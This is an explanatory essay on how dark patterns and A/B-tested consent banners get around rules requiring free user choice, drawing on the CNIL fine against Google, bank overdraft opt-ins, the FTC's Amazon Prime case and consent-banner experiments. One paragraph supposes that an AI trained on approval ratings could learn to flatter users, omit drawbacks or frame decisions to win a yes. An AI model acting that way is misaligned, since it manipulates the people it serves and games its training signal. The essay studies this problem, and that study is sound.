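# How optimizing systems get around requirements that users choose freely: evidence from dark patterns and consent banners

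## What a choice requirement is and why it can be met on paper only

A choice requirement is a rule that allows an outcome only if the person it affects has freely chosen it. European privacy law lets a website track its visitors for advertising only if they consent. Rules on subscriptions require that customers can cancel easily, and some AI developers want their systems to leave certain decisions to the user. Such rules can fail because the party asking the question usually gains from one of the answers and also designs the screen on which people answer. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in consent banners, the website notices that ask visitors to accept or refuse tracking.

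On 1 June 2021 inspectors from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, visited google.fr and youtube.com to check how the sites asked about cookies (small files that a site stores on a visitor's device and can use to recognise the device later). Accepting took one click, on "I accept". There was no button for refusing, so a visitor had to click "Personalize", switch off three settings one by one (search personalisation, YouTube history and ad personalisation) and then click "Confirm". CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021) counts five actions to refuse and one to accept.

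Google argued that no legal text required refusing to be as simple as accepting, and that anyone could refuse through "Personalize". The sites did offer a choice, as the committee accepted, and every visitor who clicked "I accept" left a record of consent. The committee still fined Google's American and Irish companies a total of €150 million. It reasoned that people browse quickly and visit many sites, so having to work out how a second page functions will put off some of those who would have liked to refuse. It also noted that Google makes most of its profits from advertising, and that an industry barometer had put consent rates on computers at 70% before sites began collecting consent explicitly in spring 2021 and at 55% afterwards.

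### What the law means by consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The "data subject" is the person the data is about. Each of the four adjectives rules out a different kind of invalid consent. The European Data Protection Board, which issues common guidance on the GDPR, explains each one with examples in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

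The requirement that consent be "freely given" protects the user's ability to refuse. A photo-editing app that does not run until its user turns on location tracking and agrees to targeted advertising has not obtained free consent, because editing photos needs neither. An employee can rarely refuse an employer's request for camera monitoring without fear of the consequences, so consent is usually the wrong legal basis at work. The protection also applies when a user withdraws consent. If an app works only partly after its user withdraws access to the phone's motion sensor, which the app never needed, the original consent was invalid. Withdrawal may still end an incentive, such as a shop's personalised discounts, as long as the customer keeps getting the ordinary ones.

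"Specific" means that consent covers a particular purpose. A cable network that has consent to recommend films based on viewing habits needs new consent before it lets outside advertisers use those habits. "Informed" means that the person knows, at a minimum, who is asking, what for, which data are involved and that they can withdraw later, all in language an average reader can follow. "Unambiguous" means that the person consents through a deliberate act. Silence does not count, nor does a box that the site ticked in advance. EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a plain-language summary, also rules out scrolling down a page.

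An inspector can check much of this by looking, such as whether the box was already ticked and whether the notice names the company. Whether the choice was free is harder to check, because that depends partly on what the person would have answered if the question had been asked differently. Regulators also disagree about when a choice stops being free. The EDPB guidelines rule out the "cookie wall", which bars visitors from a site until they accept cookies. CNIL, the French authority, is less strict. Its *Cookie regulation* (2025) states that such a wall is not illegal in itself, provided that visitors have alternatives and the site presents them in a balanced way.

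Meeting one of the four conditions can also make another harder to meet. Specific consent requires separate controls for separate purposes, and Google's sites provided three such switches behind "Personalize". Those switches accounted for three of the five steps a visitor needed to refuse.

### The wish and the click

The rule is meant to secure a decision that reflects the person's own wishes, but all anyone can store is a click. This gap matters more under the GDPR because a company that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate it, and so needs a record to show.

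Many websites handle consent through a consent management platform, a company whose software supplies the banner and records the answers. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes how this software works. When a visitor arrives, it checks their device for an earlier answer. If there is none, or if it has expired, the software displays the banner and records the response. It then passes the consent status to the site's advertising servers and to the automated auctions in which advertisers bid for space on the page. Those systems need only a yes to proceed, and the status they receive doesn't show how many clicks it would have taken to refuse.

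The answers people give to consent banners can differ from the settings they want. Nouwens and colleagues showed 40 people eight banner designs during their normal browsing, then showed them a picture of their answers and asked how well these fitted their ideal settings. The five participants who had always accepted or always refused agreed that the fit was good. Among 25 whose answers had varied, 11 agreed somewhat, three were neutral and 11 disagreed, three of them strongly. When asked why, they most often blamed the interface, because the pop-ups kept them from the page, appeared too often, or seemed to force them to accept even though they could refuse on the next screen.

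The participants were a small group of mostly young, university-educated people in the United States. Some of the eight designs had a "reject all" button on the first page, so hidden refusal options cannot explain the whole mismatch. Some participants said that they did not know what their ideal settings were. Consent therefore does not always record a preference that people already had. Sometimes they form one while looking at the banner, if they form one at all, which gives the banner's design more influence over it.

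Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A click on "accept" starts as a fair sign of willingness but becomes a much poorer one once a company chooses its banners by how many people accept.

An optimizer is any process that tries variants and keeps those that score best on a measure. The most familiar example is a firm that runs A/B tests, experiments that show different versions of a design to randomly chosen users and compare what they do. In *Dark Patterns*, a 2011 article for web designers in A List Apart, the designer Harry Brignull asked readers to guess which of three forms would win the most permissions to send customers marketing. One has plain tick boxes, and another can't be submitted until the customer picks an answer. The third has two tick boxes, the first worded with a double negative, so a customer who ticks both or neither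 gives some permission without knowing it. Brignull expected the confusing form to win. This was a thought exercise with no test data, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because if sign-ups are the only score, a mistaken sign-up counts as much as any other. A firm can therefore end up with a misleading form without anyone intending to mislead customers, simply by keeping the version that gets more sign-ups.

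The problem carries over to AI because a training algorithm is also an optimizer. Developers train AI models partly on measures of user approval, such as people's ratings of the models' answers, and training strengthens whatever behaviour gets better ratings. Like a click, a rating is a record, and it can be the same whether people approved of an answer on its merits or because it flattered them or left out a drawback. A system that is supposed to leave a decision to its user could likewise learn to present the question so that the user says yes.

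### Dark patterns, persuasion and nudges

Interface designs that exploit the gap had no common name until July 2010, when the blog post *Dark Patterns* (Brignull, 2010) proposed one. The examples were mundane, such as budget airlines that add insurance to the basket unasked and mailing lists that demand a long-forgotten password before they let anyone unsubscribe. The post was about legitimate products rather than outright scams. Their designers had used a good understanding of psychology "to trick users" into things they would not otherwise have done. Brignull's website, now called Deceptive Patterns, has since replaced the original term with "deceptive patterns" on advice from the World Wide Web Foundation, but most of the later research literature uses the older term.

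That literature never settled on a definition of a dark pattern. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), a review of the research and of early legislation, compares 19 definitions. Some require a trick or a misleading statement. Eight include the designer's intent, and ten mention neither a benefit to the company nor a harm to the user. Authors often catalogued patterns that their own definitions would exclude. In "confirmshaming", for instance, the refusal is worded to make people feel guilty for choosing it ("No thanks, I hate saving money" would be typical), but nothing is hidden or false.

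For a choice requirement, the useful definition of a dark pattern is an interface design that leads people to decisions they would not otherwise make, to the benefit of the party that offers it. This definition requires neither deception nor intent. Google's banner contained no lies, so a definition that required deception would not have covered it. *Dark Patterns and the Legal Requirements of Consent Banners* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2021) uses a list of five dark pattern strategies: nagging, sneaking, forced action, obstruction, and "interface interference", which covers visual tricks such as highlighting one button over another. Google's banner fits obstruction, which the paper defines as making a process harder than it needs to be in order to discourage an action. That definition does mention intent, but an A/B test can produce an obstructive design without anyone intending it, and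 the visitor still has to click five times.

Dark patterns work through choice architecture, which is the way options are presented, including their order, wording, prominence and the effort each one takes. Every interface has a choice architecture, since something has to come first on the page. One of its strongest elements is the default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Brignull's article for web designers recommends setting defaults to whatever is safest for the user, and having no default in important matters so that people must decide for themselves. Deceptive designers instead set the default to whatever is profitable and rely on users not noticing.

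Persuasion differs from a dark pattern because it openly tries to change what people want by appealing to their ability to think the matter over. A news site that explains how tracking pays for its reporters, and then offers two equal buttons, is persuading. If more visitors accept because of the explanation, they have changed their minds, which a choice requirement allows. A dark pattern also gets more clicks, but it can do so without changing what people want. Coercion, which works by force or threats, leaves people's wishes unchanged too, but its victims know what is happening to them.

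Nudges are harder to distinguish from dark patterns. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term "nudge", used it to mean an initiative that steers people in a particular direction while leaving them free to go their own way. The standard example is a retirement plan that enrols employees by default and lets them opt out. A default that shares personal data works the same way, since both rely on people's tendency to leave things as they are. The difference is whom the steering is meant to serve. Thaler and Sunstein later adopted the word "sludge" for the harmful counterpart, excessive friction that wastes people's time or money or keeps them from something they are entitled to.

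That line is clear enough in principle, but a regulator cannot tell from a screenshot which side of it a design falls on. A company can always say that personalised ads serve the visitor, and may well believe it. Moreover, if a rule allows an outcome only when the person has chosen it, a well-meant default that most people never notice does not satisfy the rule, however good the outcome is for them. Under the GDPR, for example, a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, regardless of who benefits.

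### The steering effect

A design's effect on people's answers can be measured whatever the motive behind it. The measurement requires a neutral design for comparison, which asks the same question but presents the options as equally as possible, for example as two buttons of the same size, side by side. The steering effect is the share of people who accept under the design in use minus the share who accept under the neutral one. Suppose a site shows each version to a large random group of visitors, and 30% accept under the neutral design and 52% under the one in use. The steering effect is then 52 − 30 = 22 percentage points, about the increase Nouwens and colleagues found when they removed "reject all" from the first page.

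For every 100 visitors who see the design in use, the site records 52 consents. At least 22 of those, or 42%, came from people who would not have accepted under the neutral design. The number may be higher, because the design in use may also put off a few people who would have accepted under the neutral one, and more than 22 others must then have accepted to reach the same total. The individual records can't show which consents these are, since each holds the same click, so the effect can be seen only by comparing whole groups of visitors.

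The 30% acceptance rate under the neutral design is a baseline, not the share of people who truly want tracking. Participants in the banner experiment who accepted every time described a general apathy about privacy and said they clicked to make the window go away. People like that will accept under an even-handed design too, so removing all steering would not make their clicks considered decisions.

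## How repeated testing finds the designs that defeat a rule

When a regulator bans a design, the firm that used it still gains from every visitor who says yes, so it will look for a replacement. How much good the ban does depends on how well the replacement works.

### The best design still permitted

Suppose that a rule permits some designs and forbids the rest, and that a firm cares only about how many visitors accept. The firm tries every permitted design it can think of and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate. Visitors then face the steering effect of that design:

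remaining steering effect = highest acceptance rate among the permitted designs − acceptance rate under the neutral design

This formula doesn't include the number of designs that the rule forbids, so a regulator could outlaw 99 designs in 100 and change nothing if the hundredth steers users as well as the others did.

Suppose 30% of a site's visitors accept under the neutral design, and four variants get 34%, 41%, 52% and 63%. With no rule, the firm uses the 63% design, which has a steering effect of 33 percentage points. If the regulator bans that design, the firm switches to the one that gets 52%. Acceptance falls by 11 points, but 22 points of steering remain, two-thirds of the original effect. If the firm's designers then come up with a fifth variant that complies with the rule and gets 61%, the ban has reduced acceptance by only two points.

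More testing can only help the firm, because the firm can discard any variant that does badly. As a rough illustration, if each new variant is equally likely to get any acceptance rate between 30% and 65%, the best of *n* variants will get, on average, 30 + 35 × *n*/(*n* + 1) percent. That is 58% with four variants and about 62% with nine. If the regulator bans half of all possible designs on grounds unrelated to how strongly they steer users, the firm can make up the whole loss by producing twice as many variants, so the rule adds some design work but doesn't protect users. Real designers learn from earlier rounds instead of choosing variants at random, which speeds up the search, though fear of a lawsuit may keep them away from the most aggressive designs.

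A busy site can also test designs quickly. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a firm needs about 39,000 visitors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference when about half of visitors accept. A site with a million visitors a day gets enough visitors for both versions in two hours. In 2009 the designer Douglas Bowman, who had worked at Google, complained that a team there couldn't decide between two blues and was testing 41 shades.

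### What the test results leave out

A typical test dashboard shows what share of visitors accepted each version, but not why they accepted. A version that gains ten points because it explains the offer better looks the same as one that gains ten points because people mistook the "accept" button for the way to close the notice. The team could ask visitors what they thought they were agreeing to, but that takes longer than reading a number, and the team may have to reject the winning version based on the answers.

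Small steps make the problem harder to see. A team might turn the "refuse" button into a link, then lighten the link's colour, then move it below the edge of the screen. Each change looks minor, and the team compares it only with the version that won the last test, so after a few rounds nobody is comparing anything with the neutral design. Going back to that design would by then mean a large fall in acceptance, which anyone proposing it would have to justify.

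Companies built this method from older sales practices and psychological research. Shops had long set prices just below a round number and advertised closing-down sales that never ended. From the 1970s, psychologists identified mental shortcuts that lead people to make predictable mistakes. In one experiment, people wrote down the last two digits of their social security number before stating the most they would pay for a bottle of wine, and the amounts varied about threefold depending on those digits. Thaler and Sunstein hoped that governments and employers would use such findings to benefit people, but businesses could use them too.

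Internet start-ups used design and programming to win users cheaply, a practice called "growth hacking". In 1996, Hotmail did this by attaching an advertisement for itself to every email its users sent. As growth slowed, companies used the same skills to get more money and data from their existing users. A/B testing settled details that psychology left open. For example, research might suggest that a deadline hurries buyers, but only a test can show whether a fake countdown works better starting at five minutes or fifteen.

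A market as a whole can also act as the optimizer. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, trace the study of "market manipulation", the exploitation of people's biases for profit, to the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar. Writing in 1999, before most companies could run online experiments, Hanson and Kysar argued that competition forces firms to exploit these biases, because a firm that declines earns less than its rivals and in time loses ground to them. If they are right, a market can settle on manipulative designs without any firm running tests or understanding why its own practices work.

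### Overdraft fees after the default changed

American banks faced this kind of pressure over overdraft fees. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how they responded when regulators changed a default to protect customers.

A bank charges an overdraft fee when it lets through a payment that the customer's account can't cover. In 2006 the median overdraft on a debit card was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repaid within a week, this was equivalent to a loan at more than 7,000% a year. The 14% of customers who overdrew five or more times a year paid over 90% of the fees. Few people chose a bank by its overdraft fees, since they didn't expect to overdraw. The fees helped to pay for "free" accounts, so a bank that gave them up would have had to charge openly for accounts, and customers notice those charges.

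In 2010 new federal rules barred banks from charging for overdrafts at cash machines or on one-off debit card purchases unless the customer had opted in. The rules did not cover cheques or regular payments. Regulators were relying on people's tendency to stick with defaults. They cited research on retirement plans, where enrolling employees by default had raised participation sharply, to over 85% of new staff in one study. They also expected banks to try to evade the rules and added several safeguards.

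| What the rules required | How banks responded |
|---|---|
| Coverage stays off unless the customer acts | Made new customers tick either "yes" or "no", so that doing nothing was no longer possible |
| Customers agree by a deliberate act | Sent stamped reply cards, put a button on cash machine screens and posted staff beside the machines |
| The official notice contains only the prescribed information | Put the sales pitch in separate documents, which the rules left alone |
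| Customers who decline get the same account terms | In some cases gave only those who agreed until the end of the day to cover a purchase |

Willis thinks the extra time to cover a purchase plainly violated the rules. Otherwise the banks mostly kept within the letter of the rules, and regulators had explicitly allowed the forced choice between two boxes.

Banks also chose their words carefully. They could collect agreements before the new default took effect, so one told existing customers "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". A bank employee explained that customers would nearly always agree once they heard that this kept their account exactly as it was. Customers who declined kept getting offers. In one survey that Willis cites, almost half of the people who had agreed gave stopping the marketing as one of their reasons. Nearly two-thirds wanted to avoid bounced cheques,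 which the rules didn't affect, and 60% wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, although there was no such fee.

By the end of 2010, 45% of the heaviest overdrafters at a group of large banks had agreed to the fees. At the banks with the most agreements, 66% had. These customers, whom regulators most wanted to protect, were more likely than others to give up the protection. They were also worth the most to the banks. Consultants advised banks to concentrate on them, and at least one bank offered its staff a bonus for signing them up. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers. By one estimate, total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%.

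Some of these customers probably wanted the coverage, and Willis doesn't claim that everyone who agreed was worse off. But in 2012, more than three-quarters of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. Over half of those who had recently paid a fee on a cash machine or one-off card transaction did not believe they had ever agreed to the coverage.

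*Making Consumer Finance Work* (Sarin, 2019) used a decade of data from every bank and zip code in the United States and found that the reform still raised consumer welfare, contrary to what prominent legal scholars had concluded. This can be reconciled with Willis's account, because a rule can help many people who would have paid a fee now and then while failing the smaller group who pay most of the fees. In Willis's own figures, only 15% of all accounts at the large banks had agreed to coverage by the end of 2010.

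Congress set much the same default for the fees that credit card companies charge when a customer goes over the credit limit, but related rules in effect capped those fees at $35 a month. The cap gave the companies less reason to search for ways to get customers to agree to the fees. Most decided that the money wasn't worth pursuing and made little effort to get customers' agreement.

### Amazon Prime

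Willis had to observe the banks largely from outside, but a lawsuit over Amazon's Prime subscription revealed internal documents from a company that was running tests. American law requires sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, get the customer's consent and provide a simple way to cancel. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this law, sued Amazon in 2023. Its *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) quotes many internal memos and emails. The complaint presents only the FTC's side, and the public version blacks out nearly all the test results, so readers can see the direction of the effects but not their size.

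Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by how many subscribers Prime had. During checkout, a full page interrupted shoppers. Its large orange button, marked "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", enrolled them in Prime, and a much less visible link let them continue without joining. A separate design department, which Amazon judged partly by how many customer frustrations it removed, had found that people were joining without realising it.

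In 2018 a team tested clearer versions on a small group of American customers. It relabelled the button "Start your 30-day FREE trial", shortened the link's text to "No Thanks" and moved the price and the automatic renewal out of the small print. Subscriptions fell, and the Prime department ended the project. The following year a senior executive, Russell Grandinetti, told staff to improve the page as much as they could "while not hurting signups". Under that condition, a team can fix a confusing part of the page only if the confusion doesn't increase signups.

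Amazon launched a clearer page across the United States in September 2020, with a "No thanks" button and a visible price. By November, Prime was clearly going to miss its financial goals, and in December executives permanently reversed the changes. A memo from that year describes projects to improve clarity as "a bad guy to total Prime member balance". In another memo, staff had traced part of the problem to their experiments, which used the existing page as the baseline and so counted any correction that reduced sign-ups as a loss.

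The fall in sign-ups doesn't prove that every lost member would have joined by mistake, since some may have wanted Prime and found the new page less appealing. But Amazon had other evidence of mistaken sign-ups. Customers who cancelled were saying in its surveys that they had never meant to join, and in 2020 the company estimated how many subscribers were unaware of their subscription.

Cancelling worked similarly. From 2016 to about April 2023, Americans cancelling Prime through the website had to use a process Amazon named "Iliad". On a computer, cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages with fifteen options, while joining took one or two clicks. The button marked "End Membership" only opened the process. According to the FTC, Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented. By that measure, customers who left partway through, believing they had finished,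 counted as successes. An internal working group found that some customers did this.

Just before the case went to trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. Jurors still had to decide whether Amazon had disclosed the terms clearly and made cancelling simple (Riley, 2025, *FTC Greenlights Amazon Prime Trial For Next Week*). The parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury had decided either question (Goodwin, 2025, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*).

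Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC expected to cover about 35 million people. It must also give customers a clear button for declining Prime and let them cancel by the same method they used to join. The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Smith (2025) reported in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* that the company maintained that it and its executives "have always followed the law".

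### Copying the winners

A firm without Amazon's resources can buy a tested design. Mathur and colleagues ran a program through about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 popular shopping websites. It added products to the basket, went on to the checkout and collected the text along the way. Software grouped similar passages, and the researchers reviewed the groups by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those searched. The real figure must be higher, because a text search misses patterns that work through colour or layout. More popular sites were more likely to have dark patterns.

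Shops got many of these patterns ready-made from other companies. The researchers traced messages about other shoppers, such as "Abigail from Michigan just bought a new stereo system", to 22 suppliers, whose code was on 1,066 of the shopping sites. Some suppliers were open about what they sold. One, Boost, had a web page titled "Fake it till you make it" on how to create fake orders. But having a supplier's code on a site doesn't show that the shop deceived anyone. Of 313 messages of this type, the researchers could establish that 29 were deceptive, and they had no way to check the ones that shops' own servers generated.

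Most of these sales tricks did not involve a choice requirement, but a way around a rule can spread by the same route. A shop owner who installs a plug-in gets the result of someone else's search without running a test or thinking about why the message works. Consent management platforms resemble these suppliers because one platform's template can appear on many websites, and sites funded by advertising have reason to prefer templates that get more visitors to consent. When many sites rely on one supplier, action against that supplier can also affect many sites at once. For example, during a crackdown on deceptive practices, the online shop provider Shopify temporarily removed a plug-in made by Beeketing, the most widely used of the 22 suppliers.

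### Whether reputation holds firms back

Firms that look beyond this week's sign-ups have a reason for restraint, because customers who feel cheated may leave and warn others. This risk sometimes restrains them, as when Google changed the labels on its search advertisements in early 2020 so that the ads looked more like ordinary results, then backed down after public complaints. Firms can also account for this risk in testing by checking each winning version against a slower measure, such as how many users remain months later.

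People at Amazon made this case repeatedly. One memo in 2020 proposed judging changes by their effect on members' trust and on the brand. That December, a working group urged the company not to "let financial impact impede efforts to build a trustworthy" service. They failed to persuade the company, at least until regulators stepped in, partly because of how Amazon measured results. A drop in sign-ups showed within weeks and counted against one department's target, while damage to trust built up slowly, could hurt sales anywhere in the company, and was hard to trace to one button.

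Retention is a poor safeguard when the firm also designs how subscribers cancel, because those who can't work out how to leave and those who want to stay both count as retained. The FTC reports that some people who entered Iliad, the Prime cancellation process, and failed to cancel used no Prime services in the following thirty days.

A backlash also requires people to notice what the firm did. Everyone who used Google could see the new labels, but a customer with an unwanted subscription sees only one more charge from a shop they already buy from. In Willis's account, 90% of people who had paid an overdraft fee said it had surprised them. Experiments have found that mild dark patterns provoke no measurable backlash, so a firm that uses only mild ones has little to fear from its customers.

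Bad publicity had some influence at Amazon. In early 2021 Neil Lindsay, the executive in charge of Prime, cited press attention and the risk of regulation when he asked colleagues to review the designs. He also asked how competitors handled sign-up and cancellation, roughly as Hanson and Kysar would have predicted. Amazon decided on changes that May, less than two months after the FTC had formally demanded information. The eventual settlement was about a tenth of the $25 billion that Prime collected in fees each year. The public record is not enough to tell whether the disputed designs earned Amazon more than the settlement cost.

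## Measuring how far a design moves people's choices

Firms that test designs rarely publish the results, so most public figures come from researchers who built their own sign-up pages and consent banners and showed different versions to randomly chosen people. Most of these experiments found that making refusal harder to find or more complicated changes people's answers, but the number of people affected varies between studies. Much of that variation comes from differences in the comparison designs and in participants' existing habits.

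### An unwanted subscription

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran two large experiments for their 2021 article *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. In one, nearly 2,000 American adults answered a survey about privacy and then read that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection service. It would be free for six months and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month, unless they declined. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's article *Dark Patterns: Can Consumers Break Out?*, although the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception at the end.

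The control version had one button for accepting and one for declining. In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". To decline, participants had to click "Other options", then click a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and give a reason. The aggressive version added a confusingly worded final question and pages about identity theft that participants could not leave until a timer ran out.

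In the control group, 11.3% of people signed up, compared with 25.8% with the mild version and 41.9% with the aggressive one. The steering effects are therefore 14.5 and 30.6 percentage points. At least 56% of the sign-ups under the mild version, and 73% under the aggressive one, came from people who would have declined if they had seen two plain buttons.

Tripling the monthly fee made no detectable difference to how many participants accepted. If they had weighed the offer, the higher fee should have led some of them to decline. In the second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz raised the higher price to $38.99 a month, and it still made no difference to acceptance when the design used dark patterns.

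The aggressive version made people noticeably angrier and led more of them to abandon the survey. The mild version provoked no measurable backlash, and it worked better on people with less education.

The first experiment could not show which tactics mattered because each version combined several. The second tested them separately on several thousand people. Hiding important information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse increased sign-ups the most. Loaded language and claims that many others had signed up had a moderate effect. Messages urging people to act now, such as countdown timers, did not increase sign-ups, although shops use them widely. They may work better on someone who already wants the product than on someone who has just been offered identity-theft protection in a survey.

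### People who were trying to refuse

These participants may not have cared enough to pay attention. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who do care can look after themselves. They built a video-streaming site with real film titles and artwork and asked more than 1,700 people, matched to the demographics of American adults, to sign up as testers. Signing up involved six privacy choices, such as whether to allow cookies or personalised ads.

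The researchers told half of the participants to make the most privacy-protective choice every time and the other half to choose as they normally would. In each half, some people saw plain screens, while others saw screens that pre-selected the less private option, made important information less prominent, required extra clicks to protect privacy, or used confusing wording. Another version repeatedly prompted people to reconsider after they chose the private option.

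In most of this research, researchers can't tell from a click whether the person meant it. In the group told to protect its privacy, however, every click that gave up data was a mistake, because the researchers had set the goal and checked that participants understood it. Obstruction, pre-selection, confusing wording and visual tricks still led many participants to give up data, across income, age, sex and education groups. The education gap that Luguri and Strahilevitz found with mild patterns may therefore not hold for every kind of choice.

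The service was a mock-up, and people following a researcher's instruction may try less hard than people protecting something they care about. But few real customers start a sign-up form with a clear instruction to watch for privacy settings. The experiment still suggests that motivation alone is not enough.

### Hiding the refuse button

Several research teams have tested the same change to consent banners, so their results can be compared. They removed the refuse button from the first page, which meant visitors had to look for it in the settings.

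Nouwens and colleagues showed a notice on every fourth page that their 40 participants visited and collected 1,280 answers. Removing "reject all" raised acceptance by 22.0 percentage points when the notice blocked the page and by 23.1 when it did not. The 95% confidence interval for the blocking version runs from 14.9 to 29.0 points. The interval printed for the non-blocking version, 16.3 to 23.0, doesn't contain the estimate of 23.1, so one of the figures must be a misprint. Nouwens and colleagues call their results a best case because the participants came mainly from a computer science department's mailing list and should understand banners better than most people.

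*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) reports a very different result. In this study, 228 people in the United Kingdom gave their first impressions of eight news sites, each with its own consent request. The requests covered every combination of three dark patterns: pre-selecting "Agree", colouring its button blue, and replacing "Do Not Agree" with "Manage options". None of the three had a clear effect. People agreed 93.8% of the time overall, and usually agreed even when the request contained no dark pattern.

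The study could have missed a real effect of dark patterns. Only 4% of participants, about nine people, changed their answer from one site to another, and the estimates depend almost entirely on them. For obstruction, the 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) runs from roughly halving the odds of agreement to multiplying them by 18. Acceptance was also already near 94%, which left little room for any design to raise it.

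Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, ran a much larger test with CNIL, which wanted reliable evidence about French users for its decisions. They had 3,947 adults in France visit three invented shopping sites in autumn 2022 to look up product details, with a chance of winning a gift voucher for correct answers. About 657 people saw each of six banners. When the banner had equal "Accept all" and "Decline all" buttons, 17% refused or personalised their settings, compared with 4% when the first page had no refuse button.

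The most realistic evidence comes from *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025). The researchers paid Americans to install a browser extension that showed one of six cookie banners, chosen at random, when they visited a new website. Participants first visited sites the researchers had picked, then browsed as usual for a week. The extension applied their cookie choices on the real sites where it could. With the baseline banner, participants accepted all cookies on 65% of visits to the assigned sites and 61% of visits during ordinary browsing. Hiding the reject button lowered rejections by 17.8% on the assigned sites but by only 9.4% during ordinary browsing.

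Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the work at the FTC, reports that hiding the reject button during ordinary browsing raised acceptance by 5.4% and left the share of people who closed the banner about the same. These figures make the most sense as percentage points, because rejection fell by 9.4 points, acceptance rose by 5.4, and most of the difference probably went to customised settings, which Jin says people chose more often when a button was missing.

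| Experiment | Participants | Acceptance with both options shown | Increase when the refuse button is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues | 40 people in the US | about 55% | 22 to 23 points |
| Graßl and colleagues | 228 people in the UK | about 94% across all designs | no clear effect |
| Bielova and colleagues | 3,947 people in France | 83% | 13 points |
| Farronato and colleagues | Americans browsing as usual | 61% | about 5 points |

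The size of the increase depends on how many people would otherwise have refused. Nouwens and colleagues found a larger increase than Bielova and colleagues, but 45% of the answers in the Nouwens study were refusals when both buttons were visible. Hiding the refuse button removed about half of those refusals. In France, where refusals were much less common, it removed about three-quarters of them (13 of 17 points). As a share of refusals removed, the design's effect was stronger in France, even though the steering effect was smaller.

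Whether people can close the banner without choosing also matters. The French participants had to make a choice before they could continue, while the American ones could close the banner, and many did. Farronato and colleagues found that rejections fell nearly twice as much on the prescribed visits as in ordinary browsing, with the same people and the same banners. Experiments that send people to unfamiliar sites may therefore overstate the effect in daily life. Even so, five extra acceptances per hundred visitors would add up to 50,000 a day on a site with a million daily visitors.

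Defaults can produce much larger effects. Christine Utz, Martin Degeling and colleagues tested banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website for their 2019 paper *(Un)informed Consent*. Nouwens and colleagues report that acceptance in that study rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the site ticked the options in advance. Hardly any visitors seem to have reviewed the options, so the figures mostly show how many people submit the default settings.

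### Colour, order and wording

Making the accept button more prominent has a much smaller effect than hiding the refuse button. When Bielova and colleagues highlighted "Accept all", 18% of people refused or personalised, compared with 17% when the buttons were equal. In the German field study, about 79% accepted when the site highlighted the button and 72% when it did not, but the researchers did not test whether chance could explain the gap. Farronato and colleagues found that greying out the other options raised acceptance by less than 2%, and Jin reports 3.1% from a later version of their results. Moving "accept all" to the top of the list raised acceptance by up to 3.8%.

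The French result is compatible with a small effect. Bielova and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of more than about 6.4 points, so it would probably miss an effect of two or three points. An optimizer with millions of visitors would easily detect an effect of that size. A regulator who ignored button colours because the study found "no significant effect" would leave firms a small but dependable gain.

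When Bielova and colleagues used the same visual trick to highlight "Decline all", 34% of people refused or personalised, twice as many as with equal buttons. Graßl and colleagues also reversed their designs in a second experiment, with 255 people. Colour again had no clear effect, but pre-selecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusal, and hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied the odds by about two and a half. Overall acceptance was 53%, compared with 94% in the first experiment, and 36% of people varied their answers, compared with 4%. The two experiments used separate groups of people, so the design may not explain the whole drop in acceptance, but the drop is too large to put down to chance.

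Wording had the largest effect in the French experiment. When a banner kept the two buttons equal but labelled them "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked", 47% refused or personalised, compared with 38% for a banner that used traffic-light colours and familiar warning symbols. Earlier experiments had found no significant difference from changing button labels, but they had compared milder alternatives, such as "decline" and "necessary-only". The word "tracked" makes it clear what people are agreeing to, but it also sounds unpleasant, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from better information.

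### Habits from earlier banners

Habit could explain why highlighting refusal had a large effect while highlighting acceptance had none. Someone who always clicks the accept button doesn't need a brighter colour to find it, but an unfamiliar banner may make them stop and look. In the French survey, half of those who accepted said they did so out of habit. Graßl and colleagues suggest that years of banners, many with no real way to refuse, had trained their participants to agree.

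This kind of measurement predates the GDPR. For *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell varied a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of a privacy tool. People consented more often when it looked like a software licence agreement, which they were used to clicking through. Polite wording lowered consent, as did buttons that stressed the decision was voluntary.

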